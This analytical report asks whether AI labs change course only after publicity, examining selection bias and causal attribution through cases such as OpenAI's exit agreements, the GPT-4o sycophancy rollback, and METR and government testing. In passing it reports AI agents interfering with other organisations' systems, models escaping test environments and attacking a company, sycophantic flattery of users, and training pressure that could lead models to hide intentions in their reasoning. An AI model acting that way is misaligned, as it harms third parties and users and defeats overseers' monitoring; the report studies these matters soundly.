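# Does only publicity move AI labs? Selection bias and the problem of attributing change

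## The claim and the two gaps in its evidence

AI labs are the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Employees, outside experts, campaigners and officials often ask them to change things such as how they test a model, what they put in an exit contract, or when they tell the public about an accident. Many critics believe that labs do not act on these requests until somebody makes them public. This belief is hard to check for two reasons. Labs do not publish a list of the requests they receive, so outsiders cannot count the ones granted quietly. And a lab that makes a change after a news story may already have been planning it.

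In the usual story, someone at a lab, or an outsider who works with it, notices a problem and objects in private more than once, perhaps through an official channel. Nothing happens until the press reports the problem, and then the lab changes course within days. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, describes much the same sequence, in which people generally complain informally more than once, try the official channel without success, and go to the media as a last resort. The response to press coverage can be very quick. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their equity, and the next day the company's chief executive promised not to cancel anyone's, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from a group that supports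 whistleblowers at AI companies.

Some critics draw the general lesson that only publicity moves AI labs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents interfered with other organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed the best known of them only after the victim had announced it, and kept at least one other quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. These cases are a slightly odd test of the claim, though, because the change they show is disclosure itself. A lab loses little by admitting something the press has already reported, so the admission doesn't show that publicity would also change how the lab trains or tests its models.

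In this report, private pressure means requests or objections that staff, outside experts, campaigners or officials put to a lab without public disclosure. OpenAI says its employees can raise concerns through managers, human resources, the compliance and legal teams and, since April 2024, an anonymous hotline. Publicity means disclosure to a wide audience through the press, an open letter, a forum post or a public campaign. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the publicity.

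The claim that publicity moved a lab is a counterfactual one. It means that without the publicity, the lab would not have made the change, or would have made it later. Critics often word the claim in a way that leaves this open. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic of having used concealed non-disparagement clauses (contract terms that forbid a person to criticise the company) and of backing off only after public criticism of a similar practice at OpenAI. The phrase "only after" describes the order of events, but most readers will take it to mean "only because".

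### Four versions of the claim

There are at least four things a critic might mean, and it is easy to slide from one to another in the middle of an argument:

- Only publicity works. Private pressure alone never gets a lab to change anything.
- Publicity works more often. A larger share of public demands than of private requests ends in a change.
- Publicity works faster. The lab might have made the change eventually, but publicity brings it forward.
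- Publicity wins larger changes. Private requests can get small fixes, while anything that costs the lab much money, time or control takes exposure.

One well-documented private success is enough to refute the claim that only publicity works, and METR's review of OpenAI's safety experiments is one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it ran experiments to test whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach dangerous capabilities. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method of those experiments under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, while METR counted eight. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six recommendations marked as urgent and partly addressed the sixth. For example, METR asked for training data closer to a particular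 biology test, and OpenAI added a set of laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. No leak, open letter or press campaign prompted the review or the changes.

A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that private advice may work when the lab wants it and the fix is easy. OpenAI had invited the advice, and had ruled out in advance any recommendation that would take more than 14 business days to carry out. The urgent item it only partly addressed was a request for clear criteria, with reasons, for classifying a model as highly capable. OpenAI answered that it had internal thresholds and did not share them. The defender may well be right, but this reply replaces the claim that only publicity works with the claim that publicity produces larger changes. OpenAI may also have been more receptive because it expected the recommendations to be published later, but it still acted on a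 private request before anyone had publicised it.

The real dispute is therefore over frequency, speed and size, which are separate questions. Publicity could succeed less often than private pressure and still account for nearly every large concession. It could also bring changes forward by a year without adding any that wouldn't have come eventually. A claim about speed needs the dates of both the private request and the news story, and the date of the request rarely becomes public. A claim about size needs a way to rank changes, which is partly a matter of judgement because it isn't obvious whether a new contract term is a bigger change than a better safety test.

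### Selection and attribution

The evidence for all three surviving versions of the claim has two separate gaps. It doesn't show which cases exist, or what caused the change in the known cases.

The first gap produces selection bias, an error that arises because the cases people can see differ systematically from those they cannot. Research on whistleblowers has the same problem. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 people from public lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries. Half first reported inside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to somebody outside it. As Beri and Baker point out, the sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, and cases in which a report had no effect, or in which nobody reported at all, often never become public. Someone who told her manager, got the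 problem fixed and went back to work would also be unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, so the figures may make internal channels look less effective than they are.

AIWI reports that "100% of cases resulted in company impact" among its six named AI cases. All six people had ended up taking their concern to the public or to regulators. AIWI started with more than 70 cases, chose the ones closest to its subject and worked from public information. It also counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, and going public more or less consists of such scrutiny. The 100% can't be read as a success rate, though the individual stories may be entirely accurate. There is also nothing to compare it with, because nobody in the collection stayed private throughout.

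Attribution is a separate problem, and it remains even when a case is famous. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written some 18,000 posts there. By the next day, OpenAI had confirmed the incident and promised to produce a framework within weeks for disclosing such events (Constantin, 2026). Publicity may have prompted the promise, but regulators may also have played a part. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it was working with dozens of government agencies, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company but did not say when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, a regulator was already involved and some kind of disclosure rule may have been on its way, whereas a later arrival would strengthen the case for publicity. Outsiders don't know the date. For each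 case, one would like to know the probability of necessity, meaning the chance that the change would not have happened by a given date without the publicity.

Closing one of these gaps would leave the other open. Suppose a lab released a complete log of private requests and their outcomes. That would remove the selection problem, but if the lab had refused a request in March and given way a week after a newspaper ran the story in June, people could still argue about whether it would have given way in July anyway. Or suppose board minutes proved that news coverage had been decisive in every famous case. We still wouldn't know how many private requests had succeeded without publicity.

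The table crosses the route a concern took with what the lab did, and gives the records that each combination tends to leave.

| Route | The lab changes | The lab does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Private only | Few records. The lab need not say who asked, and a confidentiality agreement may bind the person who did. | Fewest records. The person drops the matter, and it surfaces only through a leak or a later accident. |
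| Private, then public | Most records. There is a news story, a response from the lab and often a date for each. | Some records. The demand stays on file, but few people write about a campaign that got nowhere. |

The usual story comes almost entirely from the cell where a concern went public and the lab changed. We need all four cells to find out whether publicity works more often. Filling in the empty ones would not necessarily help defenders of private pressure, because private requests that a lab refused and the person then dropped are at least as hard to see as private successes. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article in Business Standard, gives an example. Two employees emailed OpenAI's executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had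 to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say the company added no safeguards. Months later the models broke out of their test environments and attacked another company, and reporters saw the emails. If nothing had gone wrong, the emails might well have stayed private.

Public campaigns that fail are easier to find, though people tend to forget them. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking labs to protect staff who warn about risks. AIWI records that Google did not respond to the press about it. Even a public failure can be partly hidden for a sensible reason. In AIWI's own campaign, one AI company answered a request to publish details of its internal whistleblowing systems with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer about the letter but would not name the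 company because he was still trying to work with it privately.

Comparing the two rows would not be quite fair even with every cell full. People who get what they asked for in private have little reason to call a reporter, so the bottom row consists of concerns that the lab has already turned down at least once. These are harder cases, which should make publicity look less effective than it is. But reporters pick concerns with good documents and someone clearly at fault, which should make publicity look more effective. It is not clear which effect is larger.

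Some cases don't fit either row. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, a day after launching the model, Anthropic dropped a policy that covertly limited its use for AI research. Researchers and developers had accused the company of sabotage. Publicity may have been very effective here, but there is no sign that anyone tried a private request first, so there is nothing to compare it with. Other efforts use both routes at once, such as AIWI, which Transformer describes as lobbying labs in public and behind closed doors. According to a press report that AIWI quotes, OpenAI had partly or fully addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations on its whistleblowing policy, but an outsider can't tell which route led to those changes.

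### Who would use the answer

The person with the most at stake is an employee deciding whether to go to the press. AIWI argues that evidence of how others have fared with this decision is among the most useful things an insider can have. That is surely true, but evidence drawn mostly from the cell with the most records will make going public look more effective than it is. The employee needs to know how much difference publicity would make to her own concern, and to weigh that against the harm she might suffer. Retaliation is often part of that harm. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it, although famous cases may not be typical in this respect. Staying out of the newspapers is not always safe either. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 say that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says that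 they mishandled sensitive information (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). According to Koch and his co-authors, one of the three says he heard that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

Campaigners face a similar choice with less personal risk. Attacking a lab publicly may end private talks that were making progress, but the lab may be using those talks to keep them quiet. The problem for funders is that a public campaign can show them press coverage, while an adviser working under a nondisclosure agreement may have nothing to show. METR, for example, had to submit its account of the gpt-oss review to OpenAI for approval and removed one passage at the company's request. A funder who pays for documented wins will end up paying for publicity, whether or not it achieves more.

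Regulators have to decide how far to rely on channels that the public never sees. In September 2026 the White House and the leading labs agreed on voluntary commitments, including one to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. If labs often act on private criticism, an auditor with good access could do a lot of good without publishing much. If they act mainly when exposed, the auditor's findings need to be published, and the law probably has to require it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, took the second view after the wiki incident. He told Fortune that lawmakers should expand existing laws so that the public hears of the next incident, whichever company it comes from. Regulators, unlike the others, could also order labs to keep a log of the concerns they receive and what they did about each.

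## The case that publicity is what moves labs

Very few named people say outright that only publicity moves labs. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, comes closest. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by former research scientist Alex Turner, Hinton said in June 2026 that public pressure is "the only thing" that will rein in the big AI companies. But he probably didn't mean that no lab ever grants a private request. Reining in an industry is much harder than getting one policy changed, and public pressure can also work through voters and legislatures.

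Campaigners mostly claim less than Hinton. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, a podcast interview with the head of the Midas Project, describe how public pressure "can effectively challenge much larger companies". That leaves open whether anything else works. In a forum post about pressure campaigns, Johnston wrote that they use public awareness and a company's reputation to influence its incentives, and warned that adjusting the right incentives is harder than it seems.

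PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI, claims that pressure moved Google in one case. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety testing. A month later, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), it published a thin "model card" "under pressure". PauseAI's evidence is the order of events, whereas Google presented the timing as a matter of schedule, saying in May that a fuller technical report would come with the final version of the model (Fortune, 2025). PauseAI is also less confident about publicity than its protests might suggest. Its *Theory of Change* says not to expect any one company or country to pause, because each is racing the others. PauseAI puts its hopes in a treaty or in the few firms that supply AI chips. It uses protests to build public support for that, and also lobbies politicians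 privately.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) also doesn't claim that only publicity moves labs. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that he particularly welcomed Anthropic's plan to publish its whistleblowing policy because the company seemed to be acting without a public scandal or direct pressure from regulators. AIWI had been publicly campaigning for labs to do this, though, so there was some publicity. Holly Elmore, who advocates taking AI safety to the public, thinks social change works best when insiders and outside campaigners both push for it, and that each relies on the other, according to the summary of her argument in *Explaining the Joke*.

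None of these statements uses the words "mainly" or "faster". Most of the people who made them may well believe one or both, but the strong claim that only publicity works is more common as a general feeling than as a position someone has publicly endorsed.

### Why exposure should work better

The best argument that publicity moves labs is that ignoring a public objection has more consequences for a lab than ignoring a private one. Someone who objects privately can repeat the objection or resign, and in either case few others find out. Publicity reaches several groups in the same week. Researchers who also have an offer from another lab may accept that one, customers ask their account managers about the story, and regulators start asking for documents. Staff who had never heard of the objection learn that a colleague raised it months ago without result. An executive could probably handle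 any one of these groups alone, but it is harder to give each a different reassurance when they are all reading the same article. A reporter's request for comment also sets a deadline, which an internal email rarely does.

Turner's account of his last months at Google DeepMind shows how little a company can risk by ignoring an employee who raises concerns only in private. He deliberately avoided the press throughout, even off the record. In February 2026 he emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, asking them to stop serving US immigration enforcement, and none of them replied. He then spent weeks on a 25-page proposal for limits on military uses of Google's AI, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who liked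 the proposal but said he would hear nothing for months. In late April the press reported that Google had signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose".

Private pressure seems to have failed here, but so did a fair amount of publicity. The New York Times reported on a petition that about 250 of Turner's colleagues had signed. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a public legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was resisting similar terms from the Pentagon. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified work. Google signed the contract anyway, although in 2018 it had dropped a military contract after employees protested. One obvious difference is that in 2026 the Pentagon was threatening to treat any AI company that refused its terms as a supply chain risk, and it carried out that threat against Anthropic.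 Publicity makes a choice less attractive to a company, but pressure from elsewhere may be making the alternative less attractive too.

Turner also mentions a case that doesn't fit this view well. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google said it lacked the resources, but Bloomberg saw records that mentioned an internal ethics review before the withdrawal. If the review was the reason, a private process ended Google's part in a military project in the same month that its executives were ignoring Turner's email.

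### The same request, before and after

James Ball wrote the Transformer article about whistleblowers who go to the press after official channels fail them. He thinks they may be right to see the media as a "nuclear option". His experience covers only people who reach a reporter, so we can't use it to judge how often official channels work.

Defenders of publicity have a good reply to this charge of selection bias. Suppose a lab refuses a request in private, then grants it after a newspaper prints it. The lab, the request and most of the people are the same before and after publication, so the case serves as its own comparison. It shows that the private request failed and that a change followed publicity, however many quiet successes there were elsewhere. Those missing cases matter a great deal for estimating how often private pressure works, but much less for explaining why this lab changed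 its mind.

I think of the reply as mostly right about single cases, provided that nothing else changed between the two requests.

Publicity is often not the only thing that has changed by the time a lab acts. Time has also passed, and large companies can be slow. Suppose a lab will grant 100 requests after about three months, with or without publicity. Some people wait and never talk to a reporter. Others lose patience after two months and go to the press, and the lab makes the change a month after the story runs. Each of their cases looks like a private failure followed by a public success, even though publicity had no effect.

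Private pressure can also build up. If a fifth senior employee objects in the week that the story appears, the lab may be responding to that objection, or to all five together. The people who lost the internal argument may use the article to reopen it, in which case publicity and private pressure both contributed to the change. The lab may also be responding to new evidence. A worry about what a product might do is easier to dismiss than a record of what it did to customers, and that record often becomes available at about the same time as reporters take up the story.

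The comparison is therefore most convincing when little time passes between the private objection and the reversal, the same people decide both times, and little new information arrives in between. OpenAI's exit agreements, Anthropic's severance terms and OpenAI's rules on referring users to the police are possible examples. GPT-4o's sycophancy is another, and the gap there was very short.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy, April and May 2025

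In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It told a user who jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

OpenAI gave its own account in two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The second describes the company's checks before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests that governed releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with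 the test results over the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a sharper version of the objection in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy before its release. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the team named the problem, OpenAI rejected in private roughly the same complaint it accepted in public days later, but if the testers had only a vague feeling, the public complaint was new and better.

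The dates below come from OpenAI, except those for posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which come from The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) and Fortune.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the update. |
| 25 April | Altman agrees with a user on X who finds the model "very yes-man like lately", and says he will fix it. |
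| 27 April | Altman calls the last couple of updates "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promises fixes, some that day. Late that night OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions. |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes the first post-mortem. |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes the second. |

OpenAI's explanation of the reversal is fairly vague. The company says it spent two days monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and that by Sunday 27 April the model was clearly not meeting its expectations. User feedback could mean the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, or thousands of people mocking the model on X and Reddit. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI thanks "everyone who's spoken up about this", which suggests that the public complaints mattered. The timing of Altman's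 first reply on X also suggests this, since he posted it on the day the rollout finished, before the two days of monitoring were over.

The publicity came mainly from users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of flattery and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on 30 April that several journalists who wanted to write about the problem had already contacted him, and he called it "a big story" (Willison, 2025). By then OpenAI had already restored the old version, so it was not responding to a long newspaper investigation.

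### Would usage data have been enough?

Without publicity, OpenAI seems unlikely to have rolled back the update, at least within four days, because its own data had favoured the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that users in the A/B test preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. During training, OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had been holding sycophancy in check, so more of those ratings would probably not have revealed the problem.

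Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

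The evidence is mixed. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had nearly 400 people use one of four versions of the same model to discuss policy or get help with emails. People found the version that prioritised accuracy less respectful and less satisfying than the rest. But the two deliberately sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary model, so extra flattery may stop winning approval at some point. Even so, satisfaction scores wouldn't have alerted a company to the most sycophantic version's inaccuracy. When a user in a simulated conversation kept pushing a wrong answer, that version gave accurate answers only 8.7% of the time, against 59.6% for the ordinary model, yet the people who used it didn't rate it significantly lower.

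All of these experiments were short, and people may tire of flattery after a month. OpenAI similarly wrote in its first post-mortem that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Usage might eventually have fallen and prompted a correction, in which case the public complaints would only have accelerated a change that was coming anyway. The probability of necessity therefore depends on the deadline. It is high for a rollback by 28 April, and considerably lower for some kind of correction by the end of the summer.

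The case is also weaker than it looks because public complaints gave OpenAI information as well as embarrassment. The A/B test had measured averages over a small group, but the update went out to a product with 500 million weekly users, who soon found examples too absurd to defend. If Altman had received the same examples in a private email on 25 April, he might have ordered the same rollback. The testers' failure to stop the release counts against this, but it isn't clear what examples they had or whether Altman saw them. The complaints were therefore probably necessary for such a fast reversal, but it is much less certain that they needed to be public.

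The rollback was also a small concession, because OpenAI had the old version ready and gave up little by going back to it. That version, from late March, was one of the "sycophant-y" ones that Altman had complained about. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let personality problems block a launch. These promises could matter more than the rollback, but OpenAI was already working on the sycophancy tests, and the episode made that work more urgent. Publicity seems to have sped up OpenAI's changes here but made them only a little larger.

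GPT-5, a less flattering default model, arrived in August 2025 after months of reports about users in distress. Some users complained that it was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. By October Altman was promising to let ChatGPT be friendlier again, and the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The loudest users had wanted less flattery in April, but by autumn some of them wanted the warmth back. Johnston's warning about adjusting the right incentives applies here, because a lab that responds to public complaint will respond to whichever complaint is loudest.

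## The case that private successes go unrecorded

Suppose the testers who had doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had persuaded OpenAI to hold it back. Users would have had nothing to mock, OpenAI would have had no reason to write a post-mortem, and nobody outside the company would know that private pressure had worked. Successes like this could be common and leave almost no public record. If so, the famous public cases would be a poor guide to how labs usually behave.

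### How a private success disappears

Outsiders hear of a private success only if someone who knows about the request is free and willing to talk about it, and someone else thinks the story is worth publishing. The published account must also mention the request, or the change will look like the lab's own idea.

Outside experts are often not free to talk. METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, Anthropic had the stronger power to veto publication altogether, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it never appeared. But they still wouldn't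 have learned what METR had asked for or whether Anthropic had agreed. METR says it wants to limit such powers to the removal of sensitive details.

Even when a lab approves publication, the public report may leave out the private exchange. METR's Lucas Sato has listed what METR cut from its public report on GPT-5, including some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He says none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. That assurance should satisfy readers who want to know whether GPT-5 is dangerous, but it doesn't help anyone trying to find out whether METR's advice changed anything.

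Government testers publish even less. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, says it can't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. It adds that CAISI's agreements with labs drive "voluntary product improvements", but it doesn't list any.

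The lab also tends to get the credit. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI's announcement of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, describes no particular fix and refers readers to the two companies' own posts. A lab can make a change without saying where the idea came from, and few people who read about improved safeguards in a release note will wonder who asked for them.

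Some people keep quiet because they want to go on working with the lab. Karl Koch did this when he declined to name the company that had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. He told Transformer that AIWI had offered the company help before and after launching the campaign that provoked the letter. The letter was a hostile response rather than a success, but the same motive could easily lead him to keep a success quiet, since a company that has just given way in private may not want reports of who persuaded it.

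Employees who win an argument inside a lab usually have no reason to talk about it publicly. Suppose an engineer persuades her manager to delay a launch for two weeks of extra tests. She has what she wanted, and telling a reporter could get her fired. Nothing went wrong for the reporter to investigate, and she has little to leak, perhaps a few messages and a changed launch date.

These obstacles multiply. Suppose someone who knows about a private success is free to talk in half of cases, wants to talk in a fifth of those, and half of the resulting accounts are published with the request included. Then one private success in 20 becomes public. These figures are invented, but a rate that low could arise without anyone hiding anything disgraceful.

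### A hundred requests

The visibility rate is the share of cases of a given kind that become publicly known. When successes and failures have different visibility rates, the public cases can give a badly wrong impression even if each one is reported accurately.

Suppose people make 100 private requests to a lab, which grants 40 and refuses 60. Two of the 40 successes (5%) become publicly known. Refusals make people angrier, so 20 of the 60 (about 33%) become known. An outsider who finds all 22 known cases will count two successes and conclude that private requests work about 9% of the time, when the true rate is 40%.

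Someone who knew both visibility rates could undo the error. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are successes divided by failures instead of by all cases:

true odds = observed odds × (visibility rate of failures ÷ visibility rate of successes)

The observed odds of success are 2 to 20, or 0.1. Multiplying by 0.333 ÷ 0.05 gives true odds of 0.667, which is a success rate of 40% (0.667 ÷ 1.667). The correction works because the number of known successes is the true number multiplied by the visibility rate for successes, and the same goes for failures.

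The rates affect the outsider's estimate only through their ratio. If both rates doubled, the outsider would find 44 cases instead of 22 but still get 9%. Collecting more cases in the same way therefore makes the wrong answer look better supported.

Nobody knows the real visibility rates for AI labs. The table keeps the outsider's 22 cases fixed and varies the rates.

| Successes that become known | Refusals that become known | Implied successes | Implied refusals | True success rate |
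|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 6 | 60 | 9% |
| 10% | 33% | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| 5% | 33% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 2% | 33% | 100 | 60 | 63% |
| 5% | 10% | 40 | 200 | 17% |
| 5% | 2% | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |

The same 22 cases are consistent with a success rate of either 4% or 63%. Private requests could succeed more often than they fail only if refusals are more than ten times as likely as successes to become public. That seems possible for employee complaints, but less plausible for security flaws found by testers the lab invited in, because labs like to write about those.

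Luck also matters when so few successes are known. If each of the 40 successes has an independent 5% chance of becoming known, there is a 13% chance that none of them will. The outsider would then estimate a success rate of zero, and the formula couldn't correct it because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero. A single extra leak, making three known successes instead of two, would raise the corrected estimate from 40% to 50%.

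### Missing failures

The example assumes that a third of refusals go public, which is probably far too high. Most refusals inside a company are small. Someone asks for another week of testing, her manager says no, and she gets on with her work. If there are hundreds of these for each one that reaches a newspaper, private pressure could work even less often than the press coverage suggests. Confidentiality terms and the wish to keep a good relationship with a lab hide refusals as well as successes, as Koch's unnamed company shows.

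Labs also like to advertise that they listen. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about what they had fixed after government testing. The testers have their own reasons to publicize such fixes. The UK government has drawn attention to its part in fixing vulnerabilities before systems are widely used, and Beaumont (2025), who directs UK AISI, includes the fixes in a list of ten of its achievements in *Our 2025 year in review*. Private successes of this sort probably become public at a high rate.

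A company's blog is also a poor place to look for requests it turned down. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say whether any led to no change.

Some failed public campaigns go unrecorded too, which makes publicity look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 campaigns produce seven concessions, and people remember all seven but only five of the 13 failures. Publicity will then seem to work 58% of the time instead of 35%.

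A single visibility rate for all private successes is therefore too crude. The rate might be 50% for fixes a lab is proud of and well under 1% for arguments its own staff won. Anyone applying the correction should do so separately for each kind of request, but for staff objections there may be no known successes to apply it to.

### Easy requests and hard ones

Even a complete log wouldn't give a fair comparison between private pressure and publicity, because people mostly go public with requests that a lab has already refused. This is a case of confounding, since the difficulty of a request affects both whether people go public and their chance of success.

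Suppose that 50 of the 100 requests are easy, such as fixing a bug, and 50 are hard, such as delaying a launch. The lab privately grants 35 of the easy requests and five of the hard ones, again 40 in total. People take a third of the refusals in each group to the press, so five easy requests and 15 hard ones go public.

| Request | Granted in private | Granted after publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35 of 50 (70%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
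| Hard | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| All | 40 of 100 (40%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Publicity has a higher success rate than private pressure for both easy and hard requests, but a lower rate overall, because three quarters of the requests that go public are hard. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. A manager with the full log could truthfully say that private requests do slightly better overall. An outsider who sees only the public cases would count two successes in 22 for private pressure and seven in 20 for publicity, and would think publicity almost four times as effective.

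Sorting requests by difficulty makes the comparison fairer, but not completely fair. An easy request that the lab has already refused is probably harder than the easy ones it granted, which puts publicity at a disadvantage. But publicity also benefits from being a second attempt, since some of those requests might have succeeded if people had asked again without publicity.

Critics can also discount any private success by saying that the request must have been easy because the lab granted it. Estimating how hard a request would be to grant before finding out what the lab did avoids this problem. Outsiders can sometimes do this roughly, since delaying a launch is obviously harder than correcting a sentence, but they rarely know enough to compare two changes to a training process.

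### Private successes on the record

The clearest recent private successes come from outside testers and reviewers. In July 2025 CAISI examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and found two new security weaknesses. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of a user's session. CAISI reported them privately, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

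A public campaign is unlikely to get results in less than one business day. But nobody at OpenAI had a reason to want the weaknesses, and publicity wasn't a sensible alternative because announcing a security flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. The case shows that a private report can work very quickly when the lab and the person reporting want the same thing, which few critics would deny.

Anthropic made a larger change after similar testing. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers found a general way around its defences against misuse. Anthropic says it fundamentally restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of weaknesses, rather than patching only the one found. This is some evidence against the view that private requests win only small fixes. Outsiders can't easily judge how large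 the change was, because the only public description comes from Anthropic.

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is better documented. The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. METR began its official review of a draft in August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. The two lists aren't directly comparable, because METR added some issues later and Anthropic settled others in conversation, but METR says that Anthropic's revisions addressed many of its objections.

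A question from METR led Anthropic to discover a mistake about its own training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read that text for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave its bad intentions out. METR asked how much of this pressure there had been, and Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that internal miscommunications on the subject became clear only through METR's questions, and that working with METR helped speed up some changes in its practices.

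This is probably the best public example of private pressure affecting how a lab trains its models. But Anthropic credits METR with accelerating the changes, so it might have made them later anyway. METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its list of questions, so outsiders know that the first answer was wrong but not exactly what it said.

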